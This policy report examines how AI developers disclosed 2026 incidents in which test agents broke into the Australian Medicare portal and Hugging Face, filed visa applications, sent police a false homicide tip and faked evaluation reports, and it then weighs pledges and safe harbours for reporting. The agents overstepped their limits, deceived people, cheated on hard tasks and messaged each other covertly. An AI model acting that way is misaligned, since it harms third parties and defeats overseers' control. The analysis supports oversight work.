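Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In October it added four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. In the most recent case, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation on 6 October, and OpenAI had published the case by 16 October. By then the company had extended its monitoring for misalignment to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which may explain the faster disclosure.

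The cluster in May and June is harder to interpret. Agents may have misbehaved more in those months, before OpenAI cut them off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Or OpenAI may have searched those months most thoroughly because they led up to the Hugging Face break-in. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many runs OpenAI reviewed from each month.

### The Medicare portal

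OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in a review of old records that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 19 June, an agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The failed attempt was arguably a separate near-miss.

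Most of what the public knows about the timing comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, at a senator's request. According to Information Age, they show that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI may have learned of it earlier and so waited even longer before writing to Australia.

OpenAI's email of 10 September was fairly informative for a reader with technical knowledge. The company wrote that its model had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the agency's staff treated the email as a tip about a possible weakness in the portal, and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September.

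The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A company that reports voluntarily can decide when to tell the government and when to tell the public. If the government hears late, it may have to explain an incident publicly before it has checked the company's account.

### Anthropic's agents

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also escaped a test environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Both companies later published fuller reports and admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first said. They largely blamed minor operational mistakes that had left agents with internet access, and tasks so hard that the agents cheated.

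In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to get into a range of government websites, filled out visa applications on the US State Department's site, and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). Anthropic revealed this in its own report on its testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). Some of the behaviour happened while Anthropic was using its models internally, not testing them (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

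The agents submitted twenty visa applications, one in May and nineteen in August, and officials had processed none of them at the time of the discovery, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic did not prevent the August applications, whether or not it knew about the one in May.

An AI agent can submit a visa form or a police tip through the same public service anyone else would use, without hacking anything. The people who receive it see an ordinary submission, and a government's security staff would have nothing to detect. Only the company could easily have found out that an AI system was responsible, and Anthropic was slow to notice the police tip.

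OpenAI and Anthropic had both let agents reach the live internet during tests. Anthropic has since cut off that access in its internal evaluations, much as OpenAI did. An official who saw both companies' reports could ask every other developer whether it still allows such access.

### How long the companies took

The notification lags in the table run to the first notice that anyone outside the company received, including the public.

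| Case | Date of event | Who discovered it | Detection lag | Notification lag | Who was told, and how | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later found its own role | 9 days | Same day | Hugging Face, directly; the public on 21 July | Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July |
| German wiki | By early September | Outside researchers made it public; OpenAI did not say when it knew | OpenAI did not say | OpenAI did not say | The public, in a statement | Reports by researchers and journalists |
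| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | Services Australia, by email | OpenAI's notice to the agency; a senator's request brought out the emails |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI | About 10–14 weeks | Up to about 6 weeks | The public, through OpenAI's list | OpenAI's new disclosure framework |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic | About 8–13 weeks | Under 3 weeks, if the police heard no later than the public | Philadelphia police; the public in October | Anthropic's own report |
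| Visa applications | One in May, nineteen in August | Anthropic | Under 24 weeks for the first, under 10 for the rest | Public by 10 October | The public, through Anthropic's report | Anthropic's own report |

OpenAI and Anthropic detected only one of the events within days, and in that case a victim had already raised the alarm. They found the others weeks or months later. When they told someone, they usually did so faster than they had found the event, so better monitoring would probably have saved more time than a stricter reporting deadline. The Medicare case is a partial exception, because Australia could have learned of it almost a month sooner under a deadline of a few days.

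### Who brought the cases to light

The companies themselves disclosed most of the cases. Outsiders exposed two of the six in the table, and nearly everything else on OpenAI's list would be unknown if OpenAI had not published it. But Hugging Face's notice came before OpenAI's first statement, and OpenAI wrote its disclosure framework after outsiders had exposed the wiki case. Without one alert victim and a few persistent researchers, the companies might have published much less, or published it in research documents that few officials read.

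Of the four organisations that received unwanted visits or submissions in the Hugging Face, Medicare, police and visa cases, only Hugging Face is known to have recognised that an AI system was responsible before a developer said so. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, and even it did not know whose agents were involved. The agency in the Medicare case did not notice the breach for twelve weeks. A government that waits for victims to complain will therefore miss cases that can be found only in developers' logs.

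The Hugging Face case led OpenAI to search its own logs. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, citing Reuters, reported that the company's review had found further cases of agents escaping containment before the end of July. It is less certain that the case led rivals to do the same. Anthropic reported similar breaches that month, and OpenAI's announcement may have prompted it to look for them. But Anthropic might already have been investigating, or might have known of its incidents and found them easier to admit after a competitor had gone first. Either way, OpenAI's disclosure seems to have made Anthropic's more likely.

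Several of the cases also fit Kolb and Zhou's prediction that companies will disclose bad news once they can show it is in the past. When Anthropic described what its agents had done with web access, it also announced that it had cut off that access. OpenAI added its October cases after strengthening its controls, and the wallet case involved the model family before its current flagship. The Hugging Face announcement is an exception, because OpenAI was still shutting down the models involved several days later. In that case, however, the victim had gone public before OpenAI's announcement.

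OpenAI has not said when it first knew about the wiki, and the dates in the Medicare emails do not show what it was doing in the four weeks before it wrote to Australia. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing, the process that failed in May and June. Nobody outside the company has published an assessment of that process, and METR had agreed not to make one.

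## What do voluntary pledges and government reporting channels bring in?

In the autumn of 2026, the US government asked AI companies to prevent and disclose failures like those of that summer. The requests, which are not legally binding, came in a pledge signed at the White House, a statement by a White House task force, and technical guidance from three agencies.

A government can ask companies to share information or to report incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred. A company can share a great deal of safety knowledge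 without ever formally reporting an incident.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the term that federal agencies must now use for AI, under an order Trump signed the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

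It contains four commitments:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their makers' intentions, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

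In Mascellino's account of the Accord, the only reports are those to the board committee. If OpenAI had kept all four commitments in June, when its agent broke into the Medicare portal, the monitoring might have caught the breach within days instead of weeks, and the committee would have heard of it. But the Australian government would still have depended on OpenAI's decision to notify it.

The Accord could do more about failures that some people inside a company know about but those who have to respond do not. In May, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were leaving each other messages, but the people who led the response in July did not. A committee that regularly hears from the monitoring teams might have passed that information on to them.

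Of the Accord's commitments, the outside audit comes closest to giving a government independent evidence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording that has companies "partner with" an auditor to assess the controls, but that wording does not commit them to publish the assessment or show it to an official. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could limit the questions and remove non-public information from the report. An auditor under the Accord could face similar terms.

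Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". Its text allows for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

A public promise may still carry some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can compare it with the facts when looking for misleading safety claims. This works best when the promise is precise. It would be hard to prove that a company lacked "robust internal controls", the phrase in the first commitment, but much easier to prove that it missed a 72-hour deadline.

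The companies also made their promises only to the US government. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that AI companies can cheaply treat countries differently, because they can sell the same model in all of them and do more paperwork in some than in others. If that is right, a company could brief the US government fully on an incident and tell other governments very little, including many that cannot compel it to report.

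### The demand for immediate disclosure

In October, the task force went further than the Accord by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It assigned the reporting process to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. No general federal law required such reporting, so a company that ignored the statement would have risked the administration's displeasure rather than a fine.

An enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, and the task force dealt most clearly with the recipient. Its word "immediately", like "promptly", sets no specific time after which a company is late. It also leaves unclear when the reporting period begins. If the period begins when the company discovers the incident, Anthropic could have complied fully and the Philadelphia police would still have waited about two months or more to learn that their homicide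 tip was false.

Putting the process in the Pentagon may also affect what companies are willing to report, because the Pentagon buys AI and a developer that reports a failure to it may be telling a customer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. A company has less to fear from an agency that cannot punish it. An agency that can cancel a contract is harder to classify, because it has some of a regulator's leverage even if it cannot regulate.

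Other parts of the federal process were still unfinished in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It listed sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

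### The October guidance

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more specific than the Accord about who should be told about a failure. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. A company that followed all three after the Medicare breach would have told the Australian agency, a government authority and the public. The guidance is voluntary, but NSA (2026) said in its announcement that the agencies "strongly encourage" all organisations using such systems to adopt it.

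The agencies also ask companies to open channels for receiving reports of control incidents and information from affected third parties. These channels would help a victim who suspects a particular developer. Hugging Face could not have used one at first, because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. To find out, a victim in that position would have to write to every developer, or a government would have to forward the victim's question to all of them.

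What a company should report depends partly on how serious the event was. The agencies note that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. They leave a common severity score to future work and ask each company to set its own criteria and scoring in the meantime. Two developers could therefore have the same kind of escape and, in good faith, reach different conclusions about whether to notify anyone.

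The agencies' descriptions of an incident also differ. Their guidance counts a significant breach of an agent's limits as an incident, even if it affects no one outside the company. NSA's announcement describes incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An engineer who had read only the announcement might not report an agent that tampered with its own monitoring during a test.

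The agencies give near-misses more attention here than most reporting laws do. They define near-misses, ask companies to set criteria for recognising them, and want AI agents to be easy to stop when one occurs. But when they ask for inbound channels, they mention only incidents and information from affected third parties. A company's channel might therefore not accept a report from an outside tester who noticed an open connection that no agent had yet used.

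Guidance also cannot protect a company from a lawsuit over what it reports, since only legislation can do that. The United States has had a separate information-sharing law for cyber threats, and associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress in November to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to follow the first seven practices, which reduce its risks, but to be cautious about the other three, which create a record that plaintiffs could use.

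Neither NSA's announcement nor NIST's bulletin gives a number of reports received.

### Schemes in India, the G7 and Britain

India's proposed incident database is the clearest attempt to collect reports by promising not to punish those who submit them. They would still risk bad press and lawsuits, however, unless the database also kept reports confidential or they had legal protection.

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, is a questionnaire about how an organisation manages AI risks, including how it handles incidents. The OECD opened it in February 2025 and publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An official can learn from the answers that a company has a procedure for handling incidents, but not whether that procedure has failed. When an incident comes to light, journalists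 and regulators can judge the company against its published answers.

The newest proposal is Britain's "Manchester Compact", which would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, and independent checks. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek the compact. Governments have yet to negotiate it, so it has produced no reports.

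| Scheme | What it asks of companies | Who would hear of a particular failure | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Controls, internal checks, an outside auditor, board oversight | The company's own board | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Task force demand | Immediate disclosure of incidents | The US government | Announced October 2026 |
| October guidance | Ten practices, three of them on reporting | Affected parties, government and the public | Published October 2026 |
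| Indian database | Reports of incidents, without penalties | The Indian government | Proposed in national guidelines |
| G7 framework | Answers about how they manage risk | Nobody, unless the company mentions it | Running since February 2025 |
| Manchester Compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents, among other things | Open to negotiation | Proposed 30 November 2026 |

### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

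Sixteen companies had already accepted eight voluntary White House commitments in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models before release and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring scheme based on the commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this measure, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

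These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Officials who cannot inspect a company are in the same position as the researchers. They cannot tell whether it has kept a pledge unless the pledge requires it to show how it has done so.

A high score is also little evidence that a company will report its failures, because none of the eight commitments required that. The closest was a promise to share information about emerging risks, which a company could keep by joining a forum with other developers. Four of the signers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum within a week of making the promise. Three years later, in May, OpenAI, the top scorer, noticed its agents escaping. The public first learned of those early escapes in August.

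By November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was calling the status quo insufficient. It argued that technical expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up (CNAS 2025).

Some pledges are even harder to check because their terms are not public, so researchers cannot score companies against them. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller developers.

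### What cybersecurity learned from asking

The United States relied for years on voluntary reports of cyberattacks, with mixed results. In December 2020, the security company FireEye voluntarily disclosed that intruders had broken into its network. Its investigation uncovered the SolarWinds campaign, in which spies had got into federal agencies through widely used software. The following May, criminals forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. Brandon Wales, then acting head of CISA, told senators that the company had not contacted his agency, which learned of the attack from the FBI.

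Congress passed a law in 2022 to make reporting compulsory and give the government a clearer picture than voluntary cooperation had provided. Operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

But the law also illustrates the best argument for pledges, which is that they can be made quickly. CISA missed the statutory deadline for the detailed rule, which was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord, by contrast, came eleven weeks after Hugging Face announced its break-in. A government that expects to spend four years on a reporting law needs some other way to learn about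 failures in the meantime.

While the rule was pending, CISA expanded its incident form to record details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. If reports describe techniques in the same terms, an analyst can see that two victims suffered the same kind of attack. An agency can therefore fix the lack of a common form, a frequent complaint about voluntary reporting, without new powers. An analyst could not have used such a catalogue to match the reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which each company wrote in its own format and graded in its own way.

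CISA has published a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily share information about cyber incidents. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a broader voluntary hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on the public list of known software flaws and partly on aviation's confidential reporting system. The federation wants the hub to accept a wide range of events so that agencies have as much data as possible for setting standards. Companies could then submit near-misses without first deciding whether they met a legal threshold.

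Pledges and channels can also create working contacts. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in a mailbox for public tip-offs, and staff then misread it. An agreed address and an official who knew what an agent was could have saved several days. Australia could arrange both without legislation, as could any other government whose systems an agent might enter. Neither would have shortened the four weeks before OpenAI sent the email.

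A better channel also cannot show how many incidents go unreported. Many researchers at the companies think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had described just over twenty cases. Some of those cases cover many events, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. To measure it, officials would need to see the companies' logs, and none of the American requests gives them a right to do so.

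## Do legal protections for those who report bring out more reports?

An offer of immunity was not enough by itself to bring out reports in US aviation. In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, offered not to discipline pilots and others who told it about unsafe incidents. It received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The following April the FAA repeated the offer but had the space agency NASA collect the reports, and 1,464 arrived in the first quarter.

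### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour for those who report can contain four protections. Suppose a company's AI agent copies files from a hospital's server, and the company tells a government.

- No penalty: the authority agrees not to fine the company for the breach, or to fine it less.
- No use of the report: nobody may use the report as evidence against the company, whether in a regulator's case, a private lawsuit or both. The hospital could still sue if its own logs proved the breach.
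- Confidentiality: the authority knows who reported but does not tell anyone else.
- De-identification: the authority removes identifying details and can then share the rest.

A company that gets only some of these protections may still have good reason to stay silent. If the regulator waives its fine but publishes the report, the hospital's lawyers can read it. Keeping the report secret without waiving any penalty still leaves the company exposed to the regulator, the body most likely to punish it.

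Confidentiality also differs from anonymity. An official who receives an anonymous report cannot ring the sender to ask what happened next.

### How the aviation system works

NASA's scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), followed a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

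Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The FAA pays for the system and grants the legal protection, and NASA handles the reports. The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the processing. For a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, it works like this:

1. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned of it or should have.
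2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the pilot's name stays on it.
3. If the report reveals a hazard that someone should fix quickly, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the pilot for more detail.
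5. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report, and destroys the original.
6. Reports that the analysts have selected for fuller study go into a public database.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

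The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The ban on using them is in a regulation, while the waiver of penalties is agency policy. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

These rules don't guarantee a pilot protection from a passenger's lawsuit, but de-identification provides some in practice. Once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, it has nothing that would show a court who wrote the report.

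Because the system excludes accidents, it protects people who report errors and near-misses much better than people who report harm. A similar rule for AI might not have covered OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, but it could have covered the agent's failed attempt, on the same day, to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

### The near-collision study of 1968

The US Civil Aeronautics Board tried immunity before the FAA did. In 1956 it granted immunity to pilots who reported near-collisions, and it kept their identities secret, according to an official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The board could still punish a violation it learned about from someone else. It ended the programme about three years later because new reports mostly repeated what it already knew.

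By 1968 the FAA believed that many near-collisions went unreported because the people involved feared punishment. It began a one-year study in which it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near-collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the policy to the end of 1971. After the immunity ended, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still invited reports and said that the agency would try to respond with corrective rather than disciplinary measures.

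Eisenbraun (1980) wrote in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the number of reports "fell dramatically" after the FAA revoked immunity, and that the agency abandoned the programme because it received so few. Defenders of reporter immunity have good reason to cite this episode, because the FAA was still asking the same people for the same reports.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, however. Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing at which aviation organisations were defending a later grant of immunity. He also says the immunity ended after about a year, but the FAA's own circulars show it lasted four. Pilots may also have stopped reporting because many in aviation believed the FAA had failed to share the study's data with them and had manipulated or left out some of it.

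Later figures show that pilots will report near-collisions to the FAA in large numbers without a general promise of immunity. In *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, Moore (1987) counted 758 reports from pilots and crew in 1985. Some of these pilots and crew may have protected themselves by also filing with NASA, and the FAA might have received more reports if it had restored its earlier offer.

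Moore's report also shows why such counts should be read with care. After the government dismissed most of its air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA pointed to a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions under the Freedom of Information Act and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA had been logging reports only after its inspectors had investigated them, and some had not reached its headquarters. The true number of reports had been rising since the strike, and the FAA raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589.

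A government that introduced a safe harbour during those years could have wrongly concluded that the protection had reduced reporting. Better record-keeping can cause the opposite mistake by making a safe harbour appear to have increased reporting.

### The same immunity with a different recipient

The 1976 move of incident reporting from the FAA to NASA is a better test of what immunity can do alone, because the FAA offered immunity both before and after it. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA account, describes the 1975 offer as a limited waiver of discipline for people who reported promptly and for others involved in the same incident. The waiver excluded crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. The 1976 agreement contained much the same waiver and exclusions.

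People had held back because of who would receive their reports. AOPA notes that the pilots' union said the FAA could not be the recipient. NASA knew about aviation but could not fine a pilot or take away a licence.

Of the 1,464 reports NASA received in its first quarter, 1,407 contained information relevant to safety, and more than 99% of those named the reporter. People were willing to give their names to an agency they trusted to remove them. NASA issued 130 alerts about possible hazards in the same period and got replies about 108 of them.

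Eisenbraun says reports increased roughly tenfold. This is hard to reconcile with AOPA's account, in which no reports arrived for six months, unless they began to arrive later in the FAA programme's first year. The increase was large by either account.

But besides bringing in NASA, the FAA also asked organisations of pilots, controllers and business aviators to support the new system. They agreed to recommend it to their members after the FAA made some minor changes, including removing the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft from the database. Their recommendation may account for many of the reports. Nor can anyone tell how many reports NASA would have received without offering immunity, because it has always offered some.

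### What happened when the FAA narrowed the immunity

Under the 1976 rules, one timely report gave everyone involved in an incident immunity, and the FAA dropped its investigation as soon as it learned that someone had filed. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the immunity but keep reports confidential. He argued that confidentiality alone would protect reporters, because the FAA would never see what they had written.

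Bond had figures on how often immunity blocked enforcement. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and could not take another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

The system's defenders replied with their own figures. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, wrote that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. The system's managers examined about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found that NASA held a matching report for only 175. In 21 of those, the alleged violation was deliberate or otherwise outside the waiver, so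 the FAA could still have pursued it.

Both sides had an interest in the numbers they gave. They were arguing about a fairly small share of the reports, since only about 3% concerned FAA enforcement, according to another estimate that Eisenbraun cites. Bond's opponents feared that ending immunity would also discourage many of the other 97%, because pilots often cannot be sure whether a mistake broke a rule.

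They compromised later that year. The waiver would protect only the person who filed the report, and only if that person could prove filing it and had no previous violation. The FAA would finish its investigations and could record a violation even if it imposed no penalty. In exchange, the FAA wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations.

The narrower immunity did not stop people from reporting. The system was receiving about 5,500 reports a year before the change, and it received 106,087 in 2023. NASA has collected more than 2.3 million over fifty years. But growth over four decades is weak evidence of the effect of the 1979 rules, because air traffic grew and filing became easier. Traffic alone can greatly change the number of reports. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, though reporters had the same protection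 in both years.

The compromise may have raised the number of reports without revealing any more incidents. Once one crew member's report no longer protected the others, each had a reason to file separately, as Eisenbraun predicted. NASA now combines reports about the same event into one record.

Many people file when they have no penalty to avoid, since about 42% of the reports have nothing to do with infractions, according to AOPA. Some of the other reports probably come from people seeking immunity, but not all of them do.

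A case near Las Vegas suggests that the reports were worth having, which Bond had also doubted on the grounds that the FAA already knew about most of the problems. A controller told a pilot flying at night to descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before hearing that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second to describe such an instruction in that area. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. Neither pilot had crashed, so no accident investigation would have found the problem.

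Other industries have copied the model. NASA works with the federal railroad regulator to run a confidential system for reporting close calls on railroads. Within aviation, 262 operators have 767 voluntary reporting programmes for their own pilots, mechanics and other staff, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. The spread of these programmes shows that companies and unions can agree on them, but not how many more hazards are reported as a result.

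### Where protection has achieved less

Denmark passed an aviation law in 2001 that introduced both a duty to report and immunity for reporters. Because the two began together, neither supporters of voluntary reporting nor supporters of compulsion can show whether the immunity or the duty caused any increase in reports that followed.

American cybersecurity is a more discouraging case. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of cyberattacks in the way it prescribes. It also exempts what they share with the government from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. These protections had been law for more than five years when Colonial Pipeline did not tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about the attack that shut it down.

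The 2015 law may be a poor guide to AI incidents, because it mainly covers technical clues, such as the address an attack came from. Sharing a clue about an attacker is less embarrassing than describing one's own mistake. If companies hold back even when the law protects them, lawsuits may not be their main worry. The law was also awaiting renewal in November 2026, and companies are less likely to build procedures around a protection that may lapse.

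The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, with mixed results. Companies that also committed to policing themselves improved afterwards, but companies tended to use the policy to disclose paperwork violations. Reducing penalties therefore does not guarantee that a government will hear about the most serious failures.

ASRS protects an individual pilot, who could lose a licence and whose own life may depend on fixing the hazard, whereas the environmental policy protects a company, whose managers and lawyers can weigh the waived penalty against the harm from bad publicity. An AI safe harbour for developers would be more like the environmental policy.

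### Proposals for AI

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations, one of which is to pilot safe harbours. Others include making near-miss reporting compulsory, requiring independent investigations of serious events, and specifying which data developers must preserve. GovAI is therefore proposing safe harbours as an addition to a duty to report, and a government that adopted them alone would be testing a different policy.

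*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Like GovAI, it makes this protection part of a broader regulatory regime.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that a single system can seldom be used both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them. Companies will not volunteer much to an agency that may fine them for it. The paper suggests separate systems, such as a voluntary one modelled on aviation's and one in which citizens' complaints could lead to audits. This fits what happened in 1975 and 1976, when the FAA's offer attracted reports only once someone else was collecting them.

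Some of ASRS's rules would suit AI well. The ten-day limit runs from the date when the reporter knew or should have known of the violation. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case, where it took at least 29 days to give notice. The ten days can also start before a company knows of a violation, which makes it riskier for the company to avoid looking for failures.

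De-identification will be much harder for AI reports than for aviation reports, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while thousands of pilots fly the same routes in the same types of aircraft. Anyone who read that agents taking a hacking test had broken into a platform for sharing models would know that the developer was OpenAI, even with every name removed.

Technical details can make it harder to keep reports anonymous. *Beyond Predictable Paths* draws on 23 experts to work out what reports about compromised AI agents should contain. It lists the agent's memory, permissions, tools, connections to other agents, and logs of its actions. An engineer may need all of these to understand a failure, but many of them could reveal whose agent it was. The experts also warned that reports could leak private data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

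Aviation organisations insisted on removing the make and model of aircraft from the database. If an AI agency removed the AI model's name and version, other developers could still learn about a fault in a common testing method, but customers could not tell whether the system they had bought was affected. An agency could keep the full report confidential and publish only the type of fault and the remedy. Developers would then rely mostly on the agency's discretion, because it would hold the details that NASA destroys.

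### Does protection shield negligence?

Bond complained in 1979 that immunity let people avoid responsibility for endangering others. An AI developer that skimped on monitoring could likewise avoid penalties by promptly reporting each escape.

A well-drafted safe harbour can exclude the worst conduct, but critics are right that it lets some careless people go unpunished. ASRS does not waive penalties for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the FAA can record a violation even when it imposes no penalty. The waiver intentionally covers ordinary carelessness, because ASRS was set up to collect reports of such mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many careless people the authority would have caught without the safe harbour. The FAA had inspectors and could count 116 cases it had lost because of the waiver. A government that cannot inspect AI companies would lose far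 fewer, because it would have known about few of them.

The exclusions are harder to apply to a company than to a pilot. For example, OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm in June, which a regulator could call either an honest misjudgement or a deliberate decision. The regulator would also have to decide whether a company "knows" what only one of its teams has seen.

The five-year rule would also need adjusting. A pilot who commits two violations in five years may well be careless, but a frontier developer runs a very large number of tests, and OpenAI listed 19 cases within about a month of launching its disclosure framework. If one recorded violation removed a developer's protection for five years, the safe harbour would soon cover hardly anyone. It would be more useful to withdraw protection when the same fault recurs after a report, because that would penalise the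 developer for failing to fix it.

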